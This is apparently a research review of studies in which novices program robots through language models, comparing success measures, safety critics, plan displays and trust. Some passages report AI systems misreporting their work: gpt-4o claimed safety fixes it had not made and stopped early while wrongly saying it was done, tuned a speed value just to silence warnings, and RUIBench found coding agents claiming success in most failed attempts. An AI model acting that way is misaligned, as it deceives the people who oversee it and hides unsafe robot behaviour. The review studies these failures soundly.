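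In one task, either coffee or mail would appear on the porch, and the robot had to take each to a different room. Several people wrote a program that handled only one of the two. They could test their programs in the simulation before submitting them, but a program that handled only coffee would have looked correct to someone whose test runs included no mail. One successful run is weak evidence that a program can handle more than one situation, and this applies equally to Cocobo's visitor guide.

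Other errors were specific to the programming method. Ten people using sequential programming left out a loop the robot needed to keep reacting, and eight gave a loop the wrong condition. Thirteen people wrote trigger-action rules that conflicted. Seventeen people using goal-only programming listed every step as a goal instead of stating the final result, because they were used to thinking in steps.

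Participants were fairly confident in their programs, even though more than a quarter of the sequential ones were wrong. The averages don't show whether people with wrong programs were as confident as everyone else, but trigger-action users were the most confident group and were no more accurate than sequential users. Scores on the System Usability Scale (SUS) weren't a reliable guide to correctness either. Sequential users wrote correct programs significantly more often than goal-only users, but the two groups' SUS scores did not differ significantly.

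About a third of the participants had taken a programming course or tutorial. Ayalew and colleagues also excluded 53 people who submitted empty programs. If some of them had tried and given up, the true success rates for newcomers would be lower.

### Did they program the robot "successfully"?

Ge and colleagues conclude that Cocobo enables even people with no coding experience to customize robot programs successfully. Definitions of success vary so much between studies that the results can't be put on one scale.

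| Study | What counted as success | Result | Teaching and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Participant finished the task to their own satisfaction | 16 of 16, 10 within the time limit | Sample program, tutorial video, supervised practice, extra time |
| Sato and colleagues | No overall score | 4 of 14 could not program a task because of a hint | Lecture, robot demonstration, tutorial videos, researchers on hand |
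| Woods and Seifi | Completing the task in simulation | 8 to 11 of 12 with SkillComposer, 6 to 11 with the baseline | Short overview, one practice task, unlimited prompts |
| Stegner and colleagues | No overall score | SUS of 69.9 | 26 minutes of interactive video, researcher present |
| Ayalew and colleagues | Correct result in every simulated run | 51% to 72% of programs, depending on the method | Written tutorial with a quiz, three guided practice tasks |

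Cocobo's 100% is not comparable with the 72% for sequential blocks, so the difference should not be attributed to the language model. Ayalew and colleagues ran programs repeatedly under changing conditions, and their participants worked online without the supervised practice that Ge and colleagues provided. If Ayalew and colleagues had only asked people whether they had finished, their figures would have been much higher too.

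The phrase "no coding experience" also overstates the evidence. Ge and colleagues describe their participants as having limited experience and don't report how many had none. Their results support the narrower claim that, after supervised practice, young people with limited programming experience could make a robot with five commands do something they were happy with. That is still an achievement for a system built on GPT-4, but the study doesn't establish how many of the 48 programs would have worked the following week with a different visitor.

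Woods and Seifi have the strongest evidence of success with a language model, because they recorded whether people completed set tasks. Even with the better system, a third of their participants failed to feed the simulated person.

### Would blocks or a teach pendant have worked as well?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how newcomers program the same robot task with a language model and with blocks, a teach pendant or demonstration. Sato and colleagues leave to future work a comparison with ordinary blocks or with a model that writes the whole program.

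Some experiments address this question only indirectly, by comparing ways to instruct a robot. *GenComUI* (2025) had 20 people use voice alone and voice with maps, paths and animations generated by a language model. The visual aids improved communication, but the experiment compared two kinds of feedback. *ImageInThat* (2025) had ten participants give instructions by editing images and by writing text, one object at a time.

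A simpler-looking tool may not be easier for newcomers to use. In *Hiding task-oriented programming complexity*, Villagrossi, Delledonne and colleagues (2023) had 22 non-experts program two industrial tasks, using either a teach pendant or a new interface that hid much of the complexity. Neither tool involved a language model. Learning time, programming time and the number of questions people asked were comparable for the two tools.

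The closest test of programming with and without a language model involved robotics students, so it is weak evidence about novices. In *Impact of LLM-Assisted Coding in Creativity and Robustness of Robot Controllers*, Baldini, Braccini and Roli gave 13 students three hours to write code for a simulated robot that finds a black path and follows it quickly. Seven could use the May 2025 version of Microsoft's Copilot, and six could not. The researchers then ran each program 100 times on each of five paths, two of which the students had never seen.

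The Copilot group generally finished sooner and wrote the best individual programs for the familiar paths, but the students without Copilot did better on average on every path. When the researchers made the sensor noise five times stronger, to imitate the move from simulation to a real robot, the Copilot group's results dropped while the other group's stayed roughly stable. The groups were small, and each included a few people whose programs barely worked, which strongly affects the averages. Copilot has also changed a lot since the study. Still, the result suggests, as the coffee-or-mail task did, that a program can work in the situation where its author tested it and fail in another.

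Comparing usability scores across studies doesn't reliably show which tools are easier to use. The mean scores for Cocobo, Robo-Blocks and SkillComposer are all between 72 and 74, a few points above those for Tabula and the two better-rated block methods. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, since the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 65 to 83 for Robo-Blocks and 65 to 75 for Tabula.

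It is unknown whether a language model would raise or lower the 72% that newcomers achieved with sequential blocks. The model might well write a loop that a beginner would forget, but it might also get the loop's condition wrong, and the beginner would then have to find the fault in a program they hadn't built. Any time savings are also uncertain, since participants in the block study took only about five minutes per program after the tutorial.

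Ayalew and colleagues have published their code, so much of the necessary experiment already exists. Researchers could add a language model as a fifth method, keep the same ten tasks and automatic scoring, and count how many wrong programs people submit.

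## Which errors did participants miss, and why?

A count of wrong programs shows how often people missed a fault, but not which faults they missed. The most useful evidence on which ones they missed comes from Kim and colleagues, who used five critics to score every program their 18 participants made and then interviewed the participants about how they had worked. The scores describe the faults left in finished programs, so most of the explanation for why those faults remained has to come from the interviews.

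### What the five critics check

Each critic gives one verdict for the whole program.

| Critic | What it measures | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Gap between the gripper and the objects in the scene | Gap smaller than a set distance | Gripper enters an object |
| Joint speed | Speed of a point on each part of the arm | Above a recommended limit (1 m/s in the paper's example) | Above the robot's maximum |
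| Space use | Volume the arm sweeps through during the run | More than half of the allowed workspace | Outside the workspace |
| Gripper pose | Fast movement in the direction the fingers point, which could spear someone | Risk score above a lower limit | Risk score above a higher limit |
| Pinch points | Distance between parts of the arm that could trap a hand | Close together | Dangerously close |

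The critics can miss errors too. The collision critic covers only the gripper, so it would not flag an elbow that knocks over a bottle. The joint-speed critic uses the speed of a point on the arm as a proxy for how fast the joint turns. In the earlier example, the elbow of an almost straight arm turned at 164 degrees per second while the gripper moved at 10 cm per second. The elbow would travel at only about 0.57 m/s, so a limit of 1 m/s would not produce a warning.

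To see how the scoring works, suppose a program puts a jar in the right place, but the arm moves at 1.2 m/s and the gripper clips a box on the way. The collision critic gives 0, the joint-speed critic gives 1 and the other three give 2 each:

$$0 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7$$

Another program might cause no collisions but get warnings for speed, space use and pinch points. It would also score 7, although most people would feel much safer standing next to that robot than the first one. The score is also the same whether the gripper hits one box or ten.

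### Results with and without the critics

All 18 participants had a ten-minute tutorial, the same chat and simulation, and ten minutes for each task. Nine also had a panel where they could switch each critic on or off and press "Fix". In the recycling task, the robot had to throw away several objects without hitting anything. In the sorting task, it sorted apples by ripeness for making jam. The breakfast task was the hardest and had several goals that depended on each other.

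| Task | Mean score with critics | Mean score without | Difference (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | 1.22 (0.17 to 2.28) | .026 |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | 1.22 (0.16 to 2.29) | .027 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | 1.67 (−1.10 to 4.44) | .221 |

A gain of 1.22 points is slightly more than the gain from turning one error into a warning. The difference was largest on the breakfast task, but scores on that task varied so much between participants that the difference could easily be due to chance.

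Even participants who had the critics lost, on average, more than three points out of ten on every task. A program can lose three points only if at least two critics find something wrong with it, and these participants had a tool on screen that could have pointed out all of those faults. The paper gives only total scores, so we can't tell how many of the lost points came from, say, pinch points and how many from collisions.

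Participants without critics made lower-scoring programs than those with critics, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on the System Usability Scale, NASA-TLX or a third questionnaire about usefulness and satisfaction.

### Can the language model check its own program?

It would be simpler to give the language model the safety rules and ask it to check its own work. Kim and colleagues compared this approach with using the critics on the same three tasks, without participants. In one version, gpt-4o's prompt included the critics' rules and an instruction to revise any code that might break them. In the other, the critics examined the motion after each attempt and sent their findings to the model. Both versions allowed up to five attempts, but a run ended early if the model reported that the program was complete and made no more changes.

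| Task | Model checks itself: score (attempts) | External critics: score (attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5 (2) | 8 (5) |
| Sorting | 8 (3) | 8 (5) |
| Preparing breakfast | 6 (2) | 7 (5) |
| Average | 6.3 (2.3) | 7.7 (5.0) |

When the model checked its own program, it often stopped while the program still contained collisions, high speeds or unsafe gripper angles. It would write that it had reduced the speed for safety, but the resulting motion would still break the rules. This is unsurprising, because it is as hard for a model as for a person to tell from the code how the robot will move.

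The external critics used more than twice as many attempts, so part of their advantage may come from trying again. But the self-checking model could also have used five attempts, and stopped because it wrongly reported that it had finished. A bigger weakness is that each average is based on only three scores. The two methods tied on sorting, and most of the gap comes from recycling.

Neither method solved the pinch points. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the limit of five attempts, the small function library and the arm's starting position. If the library has no function for moving the elbow out of the way, a better warning won't help much. The model had a similar problem with joint speed. It kept changing the number in `reduce_speed` until the warnings stopped, without trying a different motion.

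More capable systems still have trouble recognizing their own failures. *RUIBench* (2026) tested AI agents that operate robots and found that Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. On a set of 23 tasks, a fresh judge that saw only the final images the agent had already received recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex's judge was the same underlying model with a fresh context, so the images often contained enough evidence of failure, but the agent hadn't used it.

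In the self-checking experiment, gpt-4o worked unattended with the external critics and produced programs that scored 8, 8 and 7. Participants who had the same critics averaged 6.78, 6.67 and 5.56. The paper doesn't compare these scores, and the comparison is only suggestive because the unattended scores come from very few programs, and the participants had a time limit and could leave critics switched off. But it fits with the interviews, in which many participants said they didn't use the critics fully.

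### What participants checked and what they ignored

Participants mostly used the critics for collisions, joint speed and space use, and paid less attention to gripper pose and pinch points. One person focused on collisions because they were "the most notable issue", which makes sense because anyone watching a simulation can see that something is wrong when the gripper goes through a box. A pinch point is less obvious because it is a narrowing gap between two parts of the arm, and the program may still work well with one in it.

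Another participant wasn't bothered by joint speed because they assumed the robot would work behind protective barriers. The UR3e is a collaborative robot, designed to work near people, so this assumption was less reasonable than it would be for a factory robot in a cage. The participant apparently understood the warning but decided it didn't apply. A sentence about where the robot would be working might have corrected this, but a clearer explanation of joint speed would not have.

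A third person pressed "Fix" without examining what it changed, and described this as "just being kind of lazy". If the new program didn't work, they would press the button again. This approach has some merit, because a novice reading the revised Python is unlikely to find an excessive joint speed, and running the critics again is a better check for that fault. But as with Cocobo, a rewrite might also change something else, such as which apple goes in which box, and none of the five critics would flag it. The study doesn't report how often that happened.

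One participant left the critics until the end because they wanted to get the task working first and thought of safety as "fine tuning". Professional programmers often work in this order. But participants had ten minutes per task, so anyone who spent most of that time getting the task working had little left for anything else.

People could also learn from the critics. One participant said that they might not have known how to make sure the program was right without the critics, and that the automatic fixes gave them an idea of which numbers to change to alter the arm's movement.

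Ignoring a critic was sometimes the right decision. One participant's robot was "stuck trying not to hit the object", when the obvious solution was to move over it. Several people wanted more control than the button gave them and preferred to type their own corrections. The scoring system doesn't measure whether a participant was right to reject a fix. A stuck robot hits nothing, so an overcautious fix may raise the score while ruining the task, and a participant who rejects it may complete the task but score lower. Kim and colleagues don't report how many programs completed their tasks, so we can't tell how much this affected the results.

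All of these explanations come from individual participants. They are plausible reasons why participants missed faults, but an interview study of this size can't show which is most common.

### Problems with the evidence

Nine participants could run the software critics before submitting their programs, and the same critics then graded both groups. The scores therefore support the claim that critics help people remove the faults that critics detect. They are weaker evidence that the programs were safer in general, especially as no robotics experts checked the critics' results. A fairer test would be to have a roboticist rate the 54 programs without knowing which group made them.

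The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues ran a separate test for each task and treated p-values below .05 as significant. Even if the critics made no difference, three independent tests would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result. The usual simple correction divides .05 by three, which gives a threshold of about .017, and neither .026 nor .027 is below it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, used the same threshold in a study of people checking rules for robots, and treated a result of .025 as not significant.

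This correction is rather strict when the same people do all three tasks, and the critics group scored higher on all three. A single test of each person's average score would have been more informative. The critics probably help, but another small study could easily find no difference.

A gripper fault also kept participants from seeing the task carried out in full when they ran their programs on the real arm, although they could see the arm move. They could therefore have missed a dropped apple that would have been obvious with a working gripper. Du and colleagues found that grasping is still a common point of failure, so the experiment lost a useful opportunity to see what people notice.

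Even without these problems, a low score would not show how many errors participants missed, because they could lose the same points for different reasons. One participant might never look for a fault, another might see the warning and decide that it doesn't matter, and a third might try to fix the fault but run out of time.

### Counting misses with seeded errors

Experimenters could measure directly which errors people miss by mixing programs that contain planted errors with correct ones and asking people which they would let the robot run.

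Suppose three people each check 20 programs, ten sound and ten with a deliberately added error. Rejecting a faulty program is a hit, approving one is a miss, and rejecting a sound program is a false alarm.

| Person | Hits, out of 10 | Misses, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 10 | Correct decisions, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Ben | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Chloe | 4 | 6 | 1 | 13 |

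Ben misses no faulty programs because he rejects every program. Chloe rarely rejects a sound program, but she lets six faulty ones run. Counting only the faulty programs caught would make Ben look like the best checker, so the test has to include sound programs too.

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, combines the two rates into a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

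$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Ana's $d'$ is about 1.68 and Chloe's is about 1.03. Ben can't tell the two kinds of program apart, so his $d'$ is 0, after the small adjustment researchers make to rates of exactly 0% or 100%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, also describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task.

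In ordinary use, 5 in 100 programs might be faulty, rather than half. If Ana performed equally well, she would stop four of the five faulty programs and 19 of the 95 sound ones. Most of those stops would be unnecessary, so she might reasonably start to check less carefully. A laboratory test in which half the programs are faulty can't show whether that happens.

Nobody appears to have published a study that deliberately adds errors to robot programs written by a language model and counts how many of the errors novices catch. The technique is well established. *RoboDx* (2026) uses it on robot software, but to test whether AI agents can repair the faults.

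A classroom experiment used a convenient method for producing the faulty programs. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 917 students who used a language model to write programs in C. When the model wrote a correct program, the software had GPT-4o-mini produce five faulty versions and showed the student the first one that compiled but failed a set of hidden tests. Students could run those tests and see the failures, so the experiment measured how they repaired code they knew to be wrong. Robotics researchers could replace the hidden tests with a simulator and let participants work out whether the program had a fault.

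### Robot studies with known right answers

Some robot experiments have measured people's judgments against a known answer, though not with programs that a language model wrote for the participants.

In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017), 32 novices judged whether each of 14 arm movements would hit blocks on a table. They did this in three ways: watching the real arm with a stop button in hand, examining the planned movement on a monitor, or viewing it through a headset that overlaid it on the real table.

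| Display | Correct judgments | $d'$ | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the real arm | 60% | 0.82 | 38.9 |
| Monitor | 66% | 0.94 | 28.3 |
| Headset | 76% | 1.79 | 37.9 |

The monitor is the most relevant here, because that is how most end users would see a simulation. A simulation can display a collision, but people looking at one on a monitor still got about a third of their judgments wrong. They weren't significantly more accurate than when they simply watched the arm. The headset was better and also faster, at about 12 seconds per judgment against 19. (Watching the real arm always came first, so practice may have helped the other two.)

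People gave their highest average usability rating to watching with a stop button, the method with which they were least accurate. That rating was not statistically significantly different from the headset's. The scores aren't comparable with those in other studies because the questionnaire used a seven-point scale.

Simulation seems to help more with some faults than with others. In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) asked 93 people to predict whether robot plans would succeed. For each plan, people saw either a video of the scene or a simulation of the robot carrying out the plan. Some plans failed partway because a step was impossible at that point. In one, a one-armed robot picked up a mug and then tried to open the fridge, which it couldn't do with its gripper full. Other plans ran to the end, and people had to judge whether the result would be right.

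The simulation improved predictions by up to 18% for plans that broke down, but didn't significantly improve them for plans that ran to the end. This is probably because the simulation could display an error message when a step was impossible, but displayed none when blocks ended up in the wrong order. The wrong-beaker program would be among the plans that run to the end.

However, there were only five plans, and only two ran to the end, so the lack of a significant improvement there doesn't prove much. Every plan in the other group failed, so someone who always answered "this will fail" would have scored perfectly on those plans, just as Ben did with the faulty programs.

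The fridge example also helps to explain why people miss such faults. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people read "pick up" as something a person would do, with a second hand free for the fridge door. Participants knew that the robot had one arm, but could still imagine a person carrying out the plan.

People may also tend to approve what they are asked to check. Siu and colleagues had 62 people judge whether sets of formal rules would guarantee that a team of simulated robots won a game of capture the flag. Each set was either valid, impossible to satisfy, or loose enough to let the robots lose. Only 45% of the answers were correct, although participants earned extra money for each correct one. Most answers were correct for valid rules but wrong for rules that let the robots lose.

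Participants were nearly as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, so their confidence was almost no help in spotting errors. Formal logic is much harder to read than a call such as `pour("beaker_250ml")`, so the 45% figure shouldn't apply to robot programs made of such calls. A tendency to answer "valid" is more likely to apply, because end users who have just asked for a program expect it to work.

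People can get better at catching errors within a session. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), people were significantly more likely to miss necessary corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second. Most of the studies of generated programs had novices use a new system for an hour or two, so they may overstate how much the same people would miss after a month. They could also understate it, if a month of successful runs made people less careful.

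### Comparison: novices checking code outside robotics

Two studies of other software explain more about why people overlook faults. Neither involved a robot, so participants had no moving arm to watch.

In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025), 32 students who had taken one introductory programming course completed a total of 160 exercises. In each exercise, they read a description of what a short program should do and worked out the correct output for three inputs. They then read a program generated by a language model and predicted its actual output. Half of the programs were faulty, and the researchers told the students the code might contain bugs.

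The students got all three outputs right in 59.3% of exercises when working from the description, but in only 32.5% when working from the code. They did significantly worse when the code was faulty. At least once, 29 of the 32 students predicted what the program was supposed to do, giving the same output for the code as for the description even though the code produced something else.

Something similar could easily happen with the two beakers. A scientist who has just asked for the 500 ml beaker expects to see it in the program, and may read "500 ml" even if the line names the other beaker. The scientist has to know which beaker is right to catch the mistake, but knowing this also creates the expectation that makes the mistake easy to miss.

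The students saw the code, but the participants in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) saw only an explanation of it, much as an Alchemist user does with the editor closed. Ten marketing and sales professionals, none of whom had worked in programming or data science, looked for shortcomings in eight analyses of sales data. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes. The three best performers would receive a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base payment.

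Participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and nobody noticed some of the flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. They were better at criticizing what the explanation contained than at noticing what was missing. For example, most didn't notice that an analysis of why sales peaked on certain dates ignored holidays. They work in marketing, so they presumably knew that holidays affect sales, but they didn't apply that knowledge to the method.

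A clearer layout helped participants notice one simple flaw. The AI was supposed to find the effect of prices between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when the explanation was ordinary text. In a second survey, with 18 new participants, eight of nine noticed it when the explanation was divided into clear steps, but only four of nine did when each step also listed two alternative methods.

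These flaws were the model's own mistakes, which the researchers and participants identified afterwards, so the study doesn't provide a reliable detection rate. It does make carelessness a less convincing explanation, because people who had a warning, a reason to look and relevant professional knowledge still missed important omissions. A pharmacist could likewise overlook a missing mixing step that they would never forget when doing the job by hand.

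### Why trust is not a measure of accuracy

Researchers sometimes ask people how much they trust a robot, which is much easier than counting the errors they miss. In *Improved Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration with ChatGPT*, Ye, You and Du (2023) had 15 people assemble a plate and four screws while a robot arm fetched their tools. Participants worked in virtual reality, where a simulated arm copied the movements of a real one. In one condition, the arm responded only to exact commands such as "move forward". In the other, people could speak naturally, and GPT-3.5 interpreted the request or asked for clarification.

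People preferred the robot with GPT-3.5 to one that needed exact phrases. They finished faster with it, reported a lower mental load and gave it higher trust ratings (p < .001 for all three differences). The system also handled some speech-recognition errors, such as "school" for "screw".

The experiment did not measure whether participants noticed when the robot was about to do the wrong thing. Ye and colleagues warn that the assistant sometimes acted on its own interpretation, which could cause problems if it had misunderstood. They suggest adding an approval step before commands reach the robot. Higher trust would make that step less useful if it led people to approve commands without reading them. The study has no data on this, but it could have collected some by having the robot occasionally reach for the wrong tool and recording who stopped it.

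*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), a later experiment, measured both trust and accuracy. People who worked with a more responsive robot gave it an average trust score of 67, against 39 for the control version (p = .004). Task accuracy was 0.66 with the more responsive robot and 0.60 with the control, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .47). The main analysis included only 24 people, so it can't rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but any improvement was clearly not as large as the rise in trust.

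People can adjust their trust to a planner's accuracy when they can tell which plans are right. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that people trusted a more accurate conventional planner significantly more than one based on a language model. Adding explanations to the language model's plans did not significantly change people's trust in it.

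## Does seeing and editing the robot's plan help people check it?

Schroder and colleagues compared versions of one interface with and without a plan. People felt more in control when they could see and edit the full plan, but they were not significantly more successful at the task. Cocobo's flowchart and the pharmacists' blocks are based on the idea that novices can check a robot program better when they can see and change its steps, since a list of steps is much easier to read than Python. Neither was tested against a version without the display.

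### One robot, three versions of the interface

The 35 participants, aged from 18 to over 65, sat at a computer in front of the two Franka arms. Each had one task: setting a table, preparing a snack or clearing the table. They did it three times, with a different version of the interface each time:

- with no plan, they could only write a request, watch the simulation and rewrite the request;
- with the high-level plan, they also saw the main steps, with the arm and object for each, but could not open or change them;
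- with the full plan, they could open each step to see the smaller movements inside it, change the numbers, add or reorder steps, and play the simulation one step at a time.

Participants watched a video about each version and then had up to ten minutes to plan. All three versions included the simulation, so the comparison mostly separates the effect of the plan from the effect of watching the simulation. The separation isn't perfect, because only the full plan came with step-by-step playback.

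One participant's plan for setting the table shows what users could inspect. The main step for the spoon was to pick it up with the right arm and place it somewhere else. Expanding this step showed nine movements and the position where the gripper would release the spoon, `[0.13, 0.0, 1.11]`. The first number puts the spoon 13 cm to the right of the table's center, which matches the five inches the participant had asked for. The last number is the height. The gripper picked the spoon up at 1.01, so it released it 10 cm higher. For the bowl, the difference was only 2 cm.

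The high-level plan does not include these heights. In the full plan, a reader would have to compare two numbers several rows apart and realize that the difference meant a drop. In the simulation, the spoon should visibly fall.

### More control, but more work

After each attempt, participants filled in questionnaires about how much control they had, how well they understood the robot, how demanding the task was and how usable the system was. The researchers also scored the three subtasks.

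| Measure | Versions compared | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived control, 1 to 5 | No plan and full plan | 3.15 and 3.50 | .007 |
| Transparency, 1 to 7 | No plan and full plan | 4.34 and 4.77 | .026 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | High-level plan and full plan | 29.9 and 37.9 | .002 |
| Usability (SUS) | All three | No significant difference | |
| Task success, 0 to 3 | All three | No significant difference | |

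The gains in control and transparency are modest, at roughly a third of a standard deviation. The p-value of .026 for transparency is also fairly weak evidence when there are six outcomes (the five above and completion time) and three pairs of versions to compare. All three versions received below-average usability scores.

In the open-ended answers, 22 people said the full version gave them more control, and 19 said seeing the steps helped them understand the plan. One found it much easier to type in a position than to describe it in words. Another used the steps to see where the system had misunderstood a request. A plan should support this kind of checking, but the study didn't count how often it led someone to find a fault.

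Showing only the high-level plan made no significant difference to control or transparency compared with showing no plan. Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see the full plan and to interact with it. This overstates the result a little, because the high-level plan did not differ significantly from the full plan on these measures either. The high-level plan may have had a small effect that 35 people were too few to detect. The full version also added several features, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the benefit came from editing, seeing the smaller movements or step-by-step playback.

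People used the extra features. They revised their plans an average of 6.88 times with the full version, compared with 3.68 with no plan and 3.80 with the high-level plan. They ran the simulation an average of 7.61 times with the full version, 4.65 with no plan and 4.31 with the high-level plan. That is slightly more than one run per revision in every version, so there is no sign that people felt less need to watch the simulation when they could read the plan.

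### Why didn't people succeed more often?

The success score may have been too coarse, with a single point for, say, putting the cup within 10 cm of the bowl. Someone who noticed that the spoon would drop and fixed the problem would get the same point as someone whose spoon dropped but landed in the right place. Because the score measured only the result, a participant who found and fixed two faults could tie with one whose first plan happened to work.

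The score did reflect some differences, though. It was significantly higher for clearing the table than for setting it, and it rose with experience over the three attempts (r = .337, p < .001). The experiment would probably have detected a benefit from the full plan as large as the benefit from practice, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. With 35 people, a comparison like this has about an 80% chance of detecting an average change half as large as the spread in individual changes.

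Another possibility is that inspecting the plan adds little when the task is easy. The full plan significantly increased workload on only one task, clearing the table, which meant putting two cups and a bowl in a box. One participant called the editing features unnecessary because the positions were already correct. The researchers had also set the grasp points by hand, and the software had corrected bad grasps and likely collisions before participants saw a plan, so there may have been few faults left to find.

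If this explanation is right, there should be a benefit on harder tasks, but the paper reports no gain in success on them. Setting the table and preparing a snack are not very hard, though, and only about a dozen people worked on each task because the study split 35 people among three tasks.

Participants may also have done most of their checking by watching the simulation, where anyone can see whether the cup ends up next to the bowl. The plan is more useful for finding out why the cup ended up in the wrong place and for correcting its position. If so, the full plan might help more in a system with no simulation, or with faults that are hard to see on screen. Kim and colleagues' critics address some of these faults, such as excessive joint speed, but a list of steps does not.

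To choose between these explanations, researchers could repeat the experiment with deliberate errors, such as the wrong cup or a missing step, and count how many people find them with each version.

### How people worded their requests

Schroder and colleagues found three ways of building up a request:

- 21 people worked step by step. They asked for one subtask at a time, tested it, and combined the subtasks in a single request at the end.
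- 10 people worked cumulatively. They started with one subtask and added another to the request each time.
- 28 people described the whole task at once, then added or changed details.

These numbers add up to 59, so at least 12 of the 35 people must have used more than one strategy.

Working step by step and then requesting the whole task produces a single program, which solves a problem that Woods and Seifi's novices had. But the combined request produces a new plan, which needs its own test because the model may order the parts differently or use different positions. The earlier tests show only that the robot could do each part when asked separately.

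People did not always use the editing features when editing would have worked better. Some repeatedly reworded a request to get an object into the right place, although they could have changed one number. One participant with the full version wrote "Move the bowl to the left 3 inches" instead of editing the position. The researchers suggest that someone who thinks of a cup as "next to the bowl" may not know which number to change.

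Six participants complained that similar requests led to different plans, including the ones whose reordered steps left the arm unable to reach its target. One still didn't understand why the same prompts had worked in the first trial but not in the other two. Novices can see the order in the list of steps, but they have no reason to think it matters whether the arm moves the cup or the spoon first.

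Someone who doesn't know this may well blame their wording and keep changing it. Returning to the plan that worked is safer, and the full system makes this possible by keeping a history of earlier plans.

Correcting a plan in words can work well. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025), people asked a language model to change a robot's plan for cleaning a tray with a sponge. Everyone got a working plan, after an average of 2.4 rounds. Users rated three of the model's responses unsatisfactory because the changes were illogical or incoherent, so they did notice some faults. The study had no version without a visible plan, so we can't tell whether seeing the plan helped.

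### Outside robotics: 248 people and an assistant's plans

A much larger experiment, on software assistants rather than robots, did measure accuracy. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo as it carried out six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer.

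The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group accepted both the plan and the actions as they were. Another could edit the plan, a third could approve or correct each action, and the last could do both. People received a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result. Three of the original plans were flawed and three were sound. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered everything with all the necessary details.

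| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | Correct: no involvement | Correct: editing plan | Correct: approving actions | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
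| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 to 3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Involving people did not significantly change the overall share of correct results. Editing improved one flawed plan, for currency exchange, but made the TV repair plan and all three good plans significantly worse. It also significantly reduced the share of correct results on the alarm task.

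This suggests another explanation for the robot experiment's result. People with the full plan made nearly twice as many revisions, and some of these may have introduced new faults that cancelled out the corrections. Schroder and colleagues don't report whether that happened.

A plan can make sense to a human reader and still fail because of a limit on what the machine can do, as the currency task shows. The person wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan clearly listed both transactions under one main step. A human would have carried out both, but the assistant could do only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. To fix this, people had to split the step in two. Few produced a correct result, although the tutorial had explained the rule. Gauthier and colleagues' one-armed robot posed a similar problem when it was in front of the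 fridge with its gripper full.

The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Results improved significantly when people approved each action, because they could catch the wrong choice as it came up. Even so, more than three-quarters of the results were wrong. He and colleagues conclude that involving people during execution helps more consistently than having them edit the plan. With a robot, a person would have to approve each movement, which might suit a new task but would be tedious for one repeated many times.

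Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. Their trust counted as "calibrated" if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating. About half of the answers were calibrated in every group, which is what someone would score by trusting all six plans.

The figures for individual tasks show that people came close to doing that. Across the two groups that couldn't edit, people distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones, so their $d'$ was about zero. They accepted nearly every plan, and were no better at telling good from bad than Ben in the earlier example, who rejected every program.

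That calculation is a little too strict, because the ratings don't always match the results. The credit card plan was rated only 3, but it led to a correct result 78% of the time without any help, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a fairer test because it never worked unless someone edited it. Between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

Editing the plan did not significantly improve this calibration, and approving actions did not significantly improve people's judgment of the results. Involvement made people less confident and increased several kinds of workload. Lower confidence would be useful if it applied mainly to the flawed plans, but people did not become better at telling which plans to doubt. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", and later realized that a couple needed another look.

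GPT-3.5-turbo was already old in 2025, and a current model would probably avoid most of these mistakes. The result about people is more likely to still apply, although the participants were reading about bank transfers and flights rather than robot tasks. A robot's plan may be easier to judge if the person can also watch a simulation.

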